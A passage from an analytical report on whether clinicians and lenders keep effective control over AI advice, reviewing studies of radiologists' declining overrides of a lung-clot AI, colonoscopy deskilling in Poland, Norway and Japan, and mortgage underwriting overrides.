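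The steady rate of disagreement with negative results is only mildly reassuring. Suppose the AI overlooks 10 clots in every 1,000 scans and radiologists at first catch all of them. If they later caught only five, their disagreement with negative results would drop by about 0.6 percentage points, which is easy to miss in a rate that varies between 2% and 3%. The median radiologist's disagreement with negative results did fall sharply over the years, even though the overall rate did not.

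### Seven flags a year

With the AI in place, a radiologist with the median workload read 5.4 of these scans a month, or about 65 a year. At a flag rate of 10.7%, she would see about seven flags a year. If her rejection rate fell from 30% to 12%, she would go from rejecting about two flags a year to about one, and nobody could tell from a single case whether she had changed.

Small numbers of flags also make radiologists look more different from each other than they are. If every radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting each flag, roughly the average for the period, and saw seven flags a year, about 30% of them would reject none in a given year. About 9% would reject three or more, an apparent rejection rate of at least 43%.

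This makes one of the paper's more hopeful findings hard to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues ranked radiologists by rejection rate in each year. At the 95th percentile, among the radiologists who dissented most, the rate began at about 65%, fell to 30% by year two and rose to about 50% by year five. The 75th and 90th percentiles followed a similar path. The researchers suggest that these radiologists may have deferred too much for a while and then returned to their own judgement. If so, deference can reverse without intervention. But the rebound could also appear if each radiologist saw fewer flags in the later years, because small counts produce extreme rates. The radiologists at the 95th percentile may also differ from year to year.

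The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from around 20% to zero, but radiologists who still override the AI can have a rate of zero by chance if they see few flags. For example, someone who rejects 12% of flags in the long run and sees five in a year has a 53% chance of rejecting none of them.

The overall fall from 30% to 12–13% is based on many more cases, but it mostly reflects the behaviour of the busiest quarter of the radiologists, 42 people, who read 77% of the scans that had an AI result. A typical member of this group read 982 scans over the whole period, so she saw about 105 flags. That is enough to estimate her rejection rate to within about seven percentage points, and perhaps to compare her early years with her later ones.

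### Reading times, deaths and repeat scans

If radiologists had stopped looking closely, they might also have become faster, but the average time from order to diagnosis rose slightly, from 3.57 to 3.72 hours. For scans on which the radiologist diagnosed a clot, it rose by 23 minutes, which Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider consistent with a longer review of flagged scans. But this measure includes waiting time, and the share of scans from emergency departments grew from 56% to 75%, so something other than longer reviews could have caused the increase.

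How often radiologists hovered over the AI's key image would be a better guide. The paper reports this as an average for each radiologist over the whole period, so it doesn't show whether they looked at the AI's evidence less often as they rejected fewer flags. Because the vendor's logs timestamp each interaction, the researchers could answer this with data they already have.

The paper's abstract reports no change in mortality. Deaths within a year of the scan barely changed, from 11.71% to 11.84%, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.34% to 5.13%, an increase of more than five times its standard error. This doesn't show that the AI caused deaths, because the later period included the pandemic and more emergency patients.

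Repeat scans are weak evidence of how often radiologists were wrong to reject the AI's flags. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another within 30 days. Among those whose flag the radiologist had first rejected, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot on the second scan in 31% of cases, and both found none in 65%. The paper's percentages and test statistics imply that this group contained only 26 patients, eight of whom had a clot on the second scan. Their doctors also had some reason to scan them again, and the clots may have formed between the two scans.

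Cases where the radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI didn't flag are just as hard to judge. On 54% of the second scans in these cases, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or the treatment may have worked.

### Why did radiologists reject fewer flags?

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer three explanations: learning, automation bias and institutional incentives to agree with the AI. Changes in staff are a fourth possibility.

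A typical radiologist could hardly have learned how accurate the AI was from her own cases. She would have rejected about two flags in the first year, and may never have found out whether she was right about either. If learning explains the fall, most of it must have happened among the busiest radiologists or through conversations and departmental reviews. She is also unlikely to have formed a habit of accepting orange alerts when she saw one only every seven or eight weeks, unless other AI tools encouraged the same habit.

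Both explanations suggest that a radiologist's rejection rate should depend on how many flags she has already seen. The paper checks this only crudely, by comparing the busiest quarter of radiologists, who rejected 16.3% of flags, with the least busy quarter, who rejected 15.9%. The similar rates are weak evidence that experience with the AI makes no difference, because the least busy quarter saw only about 30 flags in total. A better test would compare radiologists working in the same month who had seen many flags with those who had seen few.

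Fear of being sued could also make clinicians less likely to reject AI advice. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes simulated malpractice cases that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues put to mock juries. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient. In a similar case involving lung cancer, 78.7% did. Jurors were more lenient towards the radiologist when the AI had also missed the problem or when they learned its error rate.

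This pressure applies mainly when the AI flags something and the doctor reports nothing, the type of disagreement that became rarer in the lung-clot study. A radiologist who worries about a lawsuit might study the scan carefully, conclude that the flag is wrong and report a clot anyway. She would have lost effective control despite paying attention, and training her to check more carefully wouldn't restore it. The mock trials show that such a fear would be reasonable, but not that it influenced radiologists in 2020.

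In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, according to Bettelheim. The effect on overrides would depend on how the laws were worded. A law that protected doctors who followed bad AI advice, but not those who rejected good advice, would give doctors even more reason to follow the AI.

Staff turnover probably explains at most part of the fall in rejections. It could produce the whole fall even if no radiologist's rejection rate changed. Suppose radiologists who reject half of all flags read 45% of the scans in the first year and then leave, while the others reject 13% throughout. The overall rate would drop from about 30% to 13%. But this is an extreme case, and some frequent dissenters remained, since the 95th percentile of radiologists' rejection rates was still 30% in year two. The obvious characteristics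 of the staff don't explain the fall. Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0%, so replacing every man with a woman would lower the rate by only about four points, and the share of women fell slightly. The growing number of emergency patients matters even less, because radiologists rejected 15.9% of flags on emergency scans and 17.2% on others.

The explanations make different predictions that researchers could test.

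| Explanation | What researchers would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Learning | Radiologists reject fewer correct flags but still reject most of the false ones |
| Automation bias | They reject fewer flags of both kinds, and look at the AI's evidence less often |
| Legal or institutional pressure | Rejections fall after a lawsuit or a change of policy, and doctors order more follow-up tests |
| Changing staff | Radiologists who stay throughout change little |
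| A better AI | Radiologists still disagree with the original version as often as before |

Telling learning from automation bias requires knowing which flags were false. Specialists could find out through a blind audit of a random sample of flagged scans from each year. If 10% of flags are false, a sample of 300 contains about 30 false ones. This would probably be enough to detect a fall from 80% to 50% in the share of false flags that radiologists reject, but not a fall from 80% to 70%. The hospital's AI flagged about 5,700 scans in all, so a larger audit is possible.

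### Too few waiting sites

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues present their results as descriptive. They plan a causal study that will use the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists and the staggered rollout of the AI across eight sites. The rollout will help less than eight separate adoption dates would, because the three largest sites, with 75% of the scans, adopted the AI within 12 days of each other in August and September 2019, about half a year before the pandemic.

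The other five sites adopted the AI between July 2020 and July 2022. By December 2020 only two were still without it, and one of those contributed just 200 scans to the study. From mid-July 2021 only one site, with 19 radiologists, had yet to adopt it. Any estimate of the AI's effect in its third year at the big sites would therefore rest on one small control site, and there is no control for the rebound in year five. Radiologists also moved between sites. The site counts add up to 777 radiologists, but only 388 different people signed reports, so some radiologists at sites without the AI may already have used it elsewhere.

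To get a baseline from before adoption, the hospital could run the AI on its archived scans, which go back to 2012, and have specialists reread some of them. Researchers could then compare how radiologists read the scans that the AI gets wrong, with and without its advice. Using one version of the AI for all years would also remove the effect of updates.

### Faster reports in Beijing

In *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied difference-in-differences to a proxy for deliberation, the minutes between a junior radiologist loading a CT scan and submitting the draft report. Two Beijing hospitals had adopted an AI that finds and measures lung nodules, Anzhen in January 2019 and Tsinghua Changgung in June 2021. The control group was head, abdominal and other scans at the same hospitals, which this AI didn't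 help with. The same 74 radiologists read both kinds of scan before and after adoption, so changes in staff can't explain the results.

At Anzhen, drafting became much faster, mostly in the second year.

| Average minutes per draft at Anzhen | Before the AI | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest scans | 9.22 | 8.46 | 6.63 |
| Other scans | 7.36 | 7.30 | 7.39 |
| Estimated effect of the AI | – | −0.70 | −2.66 |

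The effect almost quadrupled in its second year, as one would expect if people gradually stopped checking. Liu and colleagues suggest that growing confidence reduced the need to validate the AI's results repeatedly. That confidence could be justified trust or automation bias. Some of the saving is unrelated to checking, because the AI also measures nodules and writes standard report text. In earlier work, the group found that the same AI improved nodule detection and that accuracy after senior review stayed stable, but senior radiologists might have been correcting a growing number of errors in the drafts.

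The researchers excluded drafts that took less than half a minute, about 3% of the total, because such times usually reflect a technical fault. This makes sense in a study of efficiency, but it would also exclude drafts that a junior radiologist submitted after only glancing at the AI's report. A study of eroding control should count these drafts separately.

Changgung had only one year of data after adoption. The AI added an estimated 0.90 minutes to drafting there (confidence interval −0.28 to 2.08). Oddly, the estimate for both hospitals together is also an increase, of 0.86 minutes, although the estimate for Anzhen over the whole period is a saving of 1.37 minutes.

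The likely reason is that the mix of hospitals changed. Anzhen supplied 21% of the chest scans before the AI was introduced and 75% afterwards. Chest scans took longer than other scans at Anzhen but less time at Changgung. This shift would produce an apparent increase of about 1.8 minutes even if the AI had no effect at either hospital. The regression adjusts for each hospital's general speed, but not for this difference between chest scans and other scans. The separate estimates for each hospital are therefore more believable than the combined one.

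The second year of the Anzhen study fell during the pandemic, which may have changed chest scans more than head scans. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scans of other body parts are imperfect controls for that period. Because the study covers one hospital and one adoption date, it is also hard to rule out some other change in how the department handled chest scans.

### When doctors ignore the AI

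Other doctors have used an AI advisor less as time went on. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week trial of SHAKED, a tool built on several large language models, in a busy emergency department. The trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Doctors' use of it fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. The odds that a doctor would open it also fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 68% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for only about 36% four hours later. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, so bad advice is not an obvious reason for the decline.

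Fatigue may push doctors toward whichever choice takes less effort. A doctor has to open SHAKED to get its advice, so when she is tired she does without it. The lung-clot alert appears by itself, and a radiologist who disagrees has to defend her own reading, so fatigue might make her agree. The radiologists rejected slightly fewer flags at night (15.4%) than during the day (18.5%), but that difference could be chance.

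The doctors looked at SHAKED less as the shift went on, so counting every decision that differed from its unread advice as an override would make them appear increasingly independent. Four weeks is also too short to show what happens after years of use. *בני אדם טועים יותר* ("Humans make more mistakes"; Shahaf, 2026) reports that Shahar Shelly, who developed SHAKED at Rambam hospital in Israel, worries that doctors' ability to think without help could atrophy. Shelly proposes that the system leave one step of each decision for the doctor to complete alone. If the hospital stored the doctor's answer at that step, researchers would also have a regular record of unaided judgement.

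The first version of AI Consult at the Penda clinics in Nairobi gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits, and that reviewers found many cases in which clinicians did not act on correct advice. The second version ran automatically, but clinicians began to resolve many more of its red alerts only after Penda fixed the software and coached them. So an organisation can get staff to ignore an AI less often within weeks, whether or not they have learned anything about its accuracy.

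In this case, ignoring fewer alerts seems to have helped patients. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made an estimated 6% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In the later period, when they ignored fewer alerts, they made 16% fewer errors than those without the tool. Without the error data, the drop in ignored alerts might have been mistaken for a loss of independence.

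The most compliant clinicians are still a concern. By the end of the study, the 10% of clinicians with the fewest unresolved alerts had none. A clinician who resolves every red alert will also follow the bad ones, and experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts in a later trial judged 4.2% of them unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians who know their manager ranks them on this measure may also edit their notes until the alert disappears. The clinicians who ignored the most alerts improved at first but got worse again towards the end of the coaching period.

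*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that later trial, which ran at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and added no incentives to use it. The experts considered 91.8% of the red alerts they reviewed mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Yet clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in 28.4% of cases.

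By the experts' standards, these clinicians overrode the AI too much. They didn't rush either, as the median consultation took 11 minutes with or without the tool. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, and Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference after adjustment. We can learn little from even this large review about how well clinicians catch the AI's errors, because only 42 of the 1,000 alerts were unsafe or inappropriate. An error-catch rate based on those 42 would have a standard error of up to about eight percentage points.

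### Which medical data could researchers obtain?

Hospital records linked to an AI vendor's logs are the richest source of data. The lung-clot researchers combined patients' records from 2012 to 2024 with the AI's results, radiologists' interactions with it and public registries of US doctors. The records include 58 types of outcome, such as deaths, bleeding and readmissions. Both the hospital and the vendor must cooperate for researchers to get such data. The logs begin only when a site adopts the AI, and about 14% of the scans after adoption have no AI result. The linked data also don't show which diagnoses were correct.

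AI Consult runs when a clinician at Penda finishes a section of the patient's notes, so the logs contain what she wrote before the advice, the advice itself and her final version. Researchers can see which decisions she changed, which radiology logs usually don't show. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) measured uptake of the tool's earlier version from the records of every consultation between February and October 2024, and also interviewed staff. Expert reviewers still have to establish whether the advice was right, and the logs come from one private network of clinics. A clinician who expects the AI to correct her may also write a less careful first version.

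Hospital surveys cover far more places. The American Hospital Association regularly asks US hospitals about their information technology, including their use of predictive models. Researchers could use the answers to find roughly when many hospitals adopted AI, then link those dates to death rates or insurance claims. But a survey can usually date adoption only to within a year, and a hospital that reports using AI may use it in only some departments. These surveys also don't record individual recommendations, so they can't show whether clinicians overrode them.

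The American College of Radiology runs several imaging registries that pool data from many sites, including Assess-AI, which compares AI results with radiologists' reports. A registry like this could show whether agreement rises at many hospitals as radiologists get used to an AI, and whether it jumps when the vendor releases an update. But agreement with radiologists is a poor measure of the AI's accuracy if they have started to defer to it. A hospital that joins to monitor an AI it already uses also contributes no data from before adoption, unless it runs the AI on its old scans.

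## Do clinicians get worse at working without AI?

How often radiologists agree with an AI can't show whether they could still read the scans without it. That ability matters for control because a reviewer can usually correct the AI's errors only in cases she would have got right alone. The ability also seems to need practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a precision approach by hand.

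Gan and Gan also model why a sensible organisation might let such skills lapse. The better its automated checker, the less human skill adds while the checker works, so the less the organisation spends on practice. In their numerical example, an organisation with a mediocre checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With an excellent checker, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%. Gan and Gan chose the assumptions behind these numbers, so the example shows that the problem is possible but not how large it is.

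The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes any polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspected polyps on the screen, but the doctor decides how to handle each one and has to find any that the AI misses. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Researchers can measure this rate with the AI switched off.

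### A fall in detection in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced a polyp-detecting AI in late 2021. The centres were in a randomised trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so their doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 AI-free ones from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the AI arrived, while doctors were getting used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

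The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms barely changed the result. The rate fell at every centre, but by very different amounts.

| Centre | Before the AI | After, with the AI off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
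| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Rates fell most at the two centres where they started highest. As Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge, this could be regression to the mean. If Centre 3 had an unusually good autumn, its rate would have dropped anyway. The fall was also concentrated among the five female doctors, whose rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors went from 25.2% to 22.4%.

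The published confidence interval for the overall drop does not account for the grouping of colonoscopies by centre. Counting each centre as a single observation gives an average change of −6.3 points, with an interval from about −14 to +2.

### What else changed that winter?

The study had no control group, and all four centres adopted the AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies, with or without AI, in the period after adopting it, compared with 795 in the period before.

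Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025) that the extra work, rather than the AI, might have lowered detection. But the doctors may not have been busier overall, because the new patients took slots previously used for screening.

A change in the patients is a more serious possibility. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, considers it a major concern. The second group included more men, who have more adenomas, but was also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate. The researchers adjusted for both, but they didn't know why 35% of the first group and 40% of the second were having a colonoscopy, which strongly affects how likely a doctor is to find something. Zhou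 adds that the study doesn't make clear whether all the later AI-free patients were randomly assigned to that group. The study also has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

Colonoscopies with the AI switched on had a detection rate of 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before doctors had the AI. If doctors had only become worse at noticing polyps on the screen, the AI should have flagged most of those they overlooked. A lower rate even with the AI suggests that doctors were exposing less of the bowel wall to the camera, or that the patients had fewer adenomas. The difference could also be due to chance, since it wasn't statistically significant after adjustment.

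*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that the study's secondary outcomes did not significantly decline. This objection is weak for the number of adenomas per colonoscopy, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about the same proportional drop as in the detection rate, but the estimate was less precise. The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind. Doctors found about 0.06 per colonoscopy in both periods, although that was only about 50 growths before and 40 after.

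### Lost skill or changed habits?

Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. The researchers similarly suggest that doctors who rely on an AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". If they are right, the drop is closer to automation bias that has spread to cases without AI than to deskilling in the strict sense. A doctor who has stopped searching carefully may be able to start again the next day, whereas one who has lost the skill needs retraining.

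Several doctors and researchers responded in letters to the journal. Levartovsky and Kopylov cited an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved a shorter distance across the screen when the AI was on. They worried that doctors wait for the AI's markings and so miss lesions it doesn't flag. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, were less alarmed. They think doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall, and that this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend that hospitals audit performance separately with and without AI and schedule regular periods with it switched off.

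In a reply printed with the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating and said that better trials were needed to tell whether the effect was real.

### Norwegian doctors after the AI was gone

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

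| | Before | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after vs before (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before the AI, but the results don't rule out a meaningful loss. The experienced doctors started at 28.3%, or odds of 0.283 / 0.717 = 0.395. Multiplying by 0.76, the lower end of the odds ratio's interval, gives odds of 0.300, or a rate of 23.1%. The data are therefore compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, almost as large as the one in Poland. The Polish odds ratio of 0.69 is also uncertain. If the true effects in the two countries were equal, a gap at least as wide as the one between 0.69 and 0.93 would still occur about 7% of the time.

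The small drop among experienced doctors may reflect a change in their patients rather than in their skill. Patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer are about twice as likely to have a polyp as patients with symptoms, and their share of these doctors' cases fell from 11.4% in the first phase to 8.0% in the last. That change alone would account for about 0.8 points of the 1.1-point drop.

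For the less experienced doctors, the apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% comes mostly from a change in how the colonoscopies were divided among them. Three of the seven did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, and these three had found polyps least often in the first. If every doctor had kept the same rate as in the first phase, the new division alone would have raised the overall rate to 35.8%. However, these doctors were still early in their careers, and their last phase came on average 17 months after their first. They might have improved over that time without the AI, in which case a flat result would mean that they had learned less because of it. A comparison with similar doctors who never used the AI would have helped to settle this.

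The experienced doctors may not have relied much on the AI in the first place. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and they had to switch it on themselves, whereas in Poland it came on automatically. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the effect there may have been temporary, fading once the AI is removed. Pedersen and colleagues could test this with their own data by splitting the last phase into months. If doctors had picked up a bad habit that wore off, their detection rate would be low at first and then recover.

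### Three years at a Japanese hospital

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues studied a single Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms, and the same doctors worked with and without it. There were 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined without AI to 2,356 similar patients examined with it.

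The researchers tracked detection over time using cumulative summation, a running total of how far results are above or below an expected rate. If the expected rate is 25%, for example, a colonoscopy that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 to the total and one that doesn't subtracts 0.25. The total stays roughly level while a doctor performs as expected and falls if she does worse. In the colonoscopies without AI, doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25% before the AI arrived continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change.

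Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors can improve a lot in three years for reasons unrelated to AI, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who weren't exposed to it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls it robust evidence against deskilling but notes that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI. The editorial also wrongly states that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, when the Polish study included only experienced ones.

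In 2026 the same journal published an exchange about a different part of the results. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that doctors had found serious growths more often without the AI than with it, and suggested that the AI distracts doctors with trivial polyps. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers confirmed that invasive cancers were 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it, and that high-grade adenomas were 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it.

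These percentages don't match the number of patients. The reply also reports 31 and 16 cancers (1.3% and 0.7% of each group's patients) and 79 and 72 high-grade adenomas (3.4% and 3.1%). The published percentages appear to be shares of all the growths doctors found. Because the AI helped doctors find many more small growths, the serious ones made up a smaller share. Measured per patient, the difference in high-grade adenomas almost disappears. The difference in cancers remains, but a split at least as uneven as 31 to 16 would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the evidence is much weaker than the published p-value of 0.001 suggests.

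The researchers also replied that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, so doctors were unlikely to have overlooked them. They added that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways that matching had missed. That explanation is plausible, but it also weakens the study's other comparisons between patients examined with and without AI. The trend over time in colonoscopies done without AI depends less on that matching.

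### Can all three results be right?

The studies measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, six of them experienced | 53, no novices |
| AI-free colonoscopies analysed | 1,443 | 3,274 | 2,356 |
| Was the AI removed? | No, off on some days | Yes | No, absent from half the rooms |
| Length of study | Six months | Three and a half years | Three years |
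| Outcome | Any adenoma | Any polyp of 5 mm or more | Adenoma detection over time |
| Result without AI | Fell by 6 points | No significant change | No decline |

The Japanese result is harder to reconcile with progressive deskilling than the Norwegian one. Like the Polish doctors, the Japanese doctors alternated between working with and without AI, but for much longer. If the Polish drop had been the start of a steady loss of skill, we would expect some sign of it in Japan after three years. A quick change of habit in Poland, or a change in patients there, would fit the Polish and Japanese results better.

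The Norwegian outcome excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, the ones AI helps most to find, so a loss of skill limited to small polyps would not show up. Such a loss might do patients little harm, since small polyps are much less likely to be dangerous.

None of the studies measured how well doctors find the growths that the AI misses, which is the skill that matters most for control. A doctor could get worse at spotting polyps that the AI detects reliably and still catch its errors, or she could keep a good overall detection rate while getting worse at spotting the unusual growths that it tends to overlook. Levartovsky and Kopylov were particularly concerned about sessile serrated lesions, which look quite different from ordinary adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues agreed that deskilling might be worse for these lesions, but the detection rate they measured didn't include them.

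There is even less evidence about trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies than those who hadn't, but it compared only six people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, classifies the Polish finding as a signal from a single study that may be confounded.

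### How waiting centres would have helped

Suppose two of the four Polish centres had adopted the AI in December 2021 as planned and the other two had waited until the following summer. The suspension of screening would have affected all four. If detection without AI had fallen from 28.4% to 22.4% at the early centres and from 28.4% to 24.4% at the later ones, the difference-in-differences estimate of the AI's effect would be a fall of only 2 percentage points. If detection at the later centres had stayed at 28.4%, the estimate would be a fall of 6 points.

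Unaided detection, unlike overrides, can be measured both before and after a centre adopts AI. To measure it after adoption, the early centres would have to keep some days without AI, chosen at random as in the Polish trial. If doctors chose when to switch the AI off, they might do so mainly for easy patients.

Colonoscopies done without AI at a centre that already uses it can't replace centres still waiting for AI as a comparison group. In the second period in Poland, the detection rate was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, so the AI seemed to add 2.9 points. But detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than in the period before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits in this way, because doctors who used it for some patients may have performed worse than usual with the rest.

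Splitting the same 1,443 colonoscopies between early and waiting centres would also double the standard error, from about 2.3 points to 4.6, so even a 6-point effect would not be statistically significant. The study would need about 5,800 colonoscopies to match the original precision, and more centres to average out local changes. With several years of data, an event study could help separate a change of habit from deskilling. A change of habit would probably appear within months and level off, while deskilling should get worse the longer doctors use the AI.

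### Endoscopy registries

National quality registries already collect enough colonoscopy data for such a study. Norway's registry, Gastronet, records the patient's age and sex, the reason for the colonoscopy, how clean the bowel was, how long the inspection took and whether the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. An anonymous number links each record to a doctor and a centre, so researchers could follow the same doctors before and after they start using AI. Gastronet's *resultater koloskopi endoskopører* page lists results by doctor for every year from 2014 to 2023.

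*Differences in colonoscopy performance among four endoscopy centers in Western Norway* (Pedersen, Engjom and colleagues, 2025) used two years of Gastronet data on 14,765 patients, about ten times as many as in the Polish comparison. The results show why the reason for each colonoscopy matters. Doctors found a polyp of 5 mm or more in 44.9% of surveillance patients but only 14.6% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. Patients with inflammatory bowel disease made up 31.2% of patients at one centre and 1.3% at another. If a centre received more of these patients after adopting AI, its doctors could appear to be losing skill even if they were not.

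Reporting is also incomplete. Centres reported between 62% and 94% of their colonoscopies to Gastronet, according to the researchers' comparison with the national patient register. One centre's share fell from 93.9% to 82.9% in a year. If the colonoscopies it stopped reporting had a detection rate 20 percentage points lower than the rest, its recorded rate would rise by about 2 points without any change in skill.

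Austria has had a similar quality programme since 2007. *Colorectal Cancer and Precursor Lesion Prevalence in Adults Younger Than 50 Years* used data from 305,229 of its screening colonoscopies. The programme collects laboratory reports on the tissue that doctors remove, so researchers can count adenomas rather than rely on a doctor's estimate of polyp size. But only about 45% of Austrian endoscopists take part, and they may be unusually interested in quality. They also receive feedback on their detection rates twice a year, which might prompt them to correct a decline that would have continued without it.

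The Gastronet variables used in the Norwegian studies don't include the date each centre adopted AI. Researchers could get the dates from a survey. In an earlier project, *Gastronet survey on the use of one- or two-person technique*, researchers emailed 100 doctors at 18 hospitals to ask how they inserted the colonoscope, then compared the answers with their registry results. But doctors are unlikely to remember which patients they examined without AI, so the registry would need to record whether it was on during each colonoscopy. Otherwise, after adoption, researchers could measure only how well the doctor and the AI perform together, and a rising detection rate could hide a decline in the doctor's own ability.

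## What can the records of lenders and other firms show?

Mortgage lenders, unlike endoscopy registries, have to record what the software recommended in each case. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used nearly nine million US mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019 to study discrimination. The same records show how often people depart from an automated recommendation. The recommendations come from statistical models of default, some much older than today's AI, but these models have the same role as an AI advisor.

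### How a mortgage application reaches a decision

A loan officer helps the applicant fill in the forms and collect payslips, tax returns and bank statements, but doesn't decide whether to lend. The lender enters the information into an automated underwriting system, usually one belonging to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, or to the Federal Housing Administration, which insures them. The system assesses whether the loan is low-risk enough to approve and whether it meets the loan programme's rules. An underwriter in a separate department then checks the documents and makes the final decision. She may apply overlays, which are lending standards stricter than the system's. She may also approve someone the system turned down, for instance if the applicant has a good explanation for a missed payment.

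The industry calls a denial against a positive recommendation a high-side override, and an approval against a negative one a low-side override. At the rates that Bhutta and colleagues report, the system recommends approving about 940 of 1,000 typical applications, and lenders deny 66 of them. It recommends against the other 60, and lenders approve 24 of those. Lenders therefore override 9% of the recommendations, and nearly three-quarters of the overrides are denials.

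Lenders have two main reasons to track overrides. The first is the risk that a model fails. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, US bank regulators told banks to document overrides, examine the reasons for them and track their outcomes, because frequent overrides may mean that the model has a problem. The second reason is fair-lending law, which forbids lenders to treat equally risky applicants differently because of their race. The software is not allowed to consider race, but a person's bias could enter the process through an override. After adjusting for recorded risk, Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders denied Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants one to two percentage points more often than White ones. They attribute at least part of this gap to risks that the data don't include.

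Some of these overrides aren't disagreements with the system. If the underwriter can't verify an applicant's income, or the house turns out to be worth less than expected, she may deny a loan that the system approved on the original figures. The system might also have rejected it given the corrected figures.

### What the public can see

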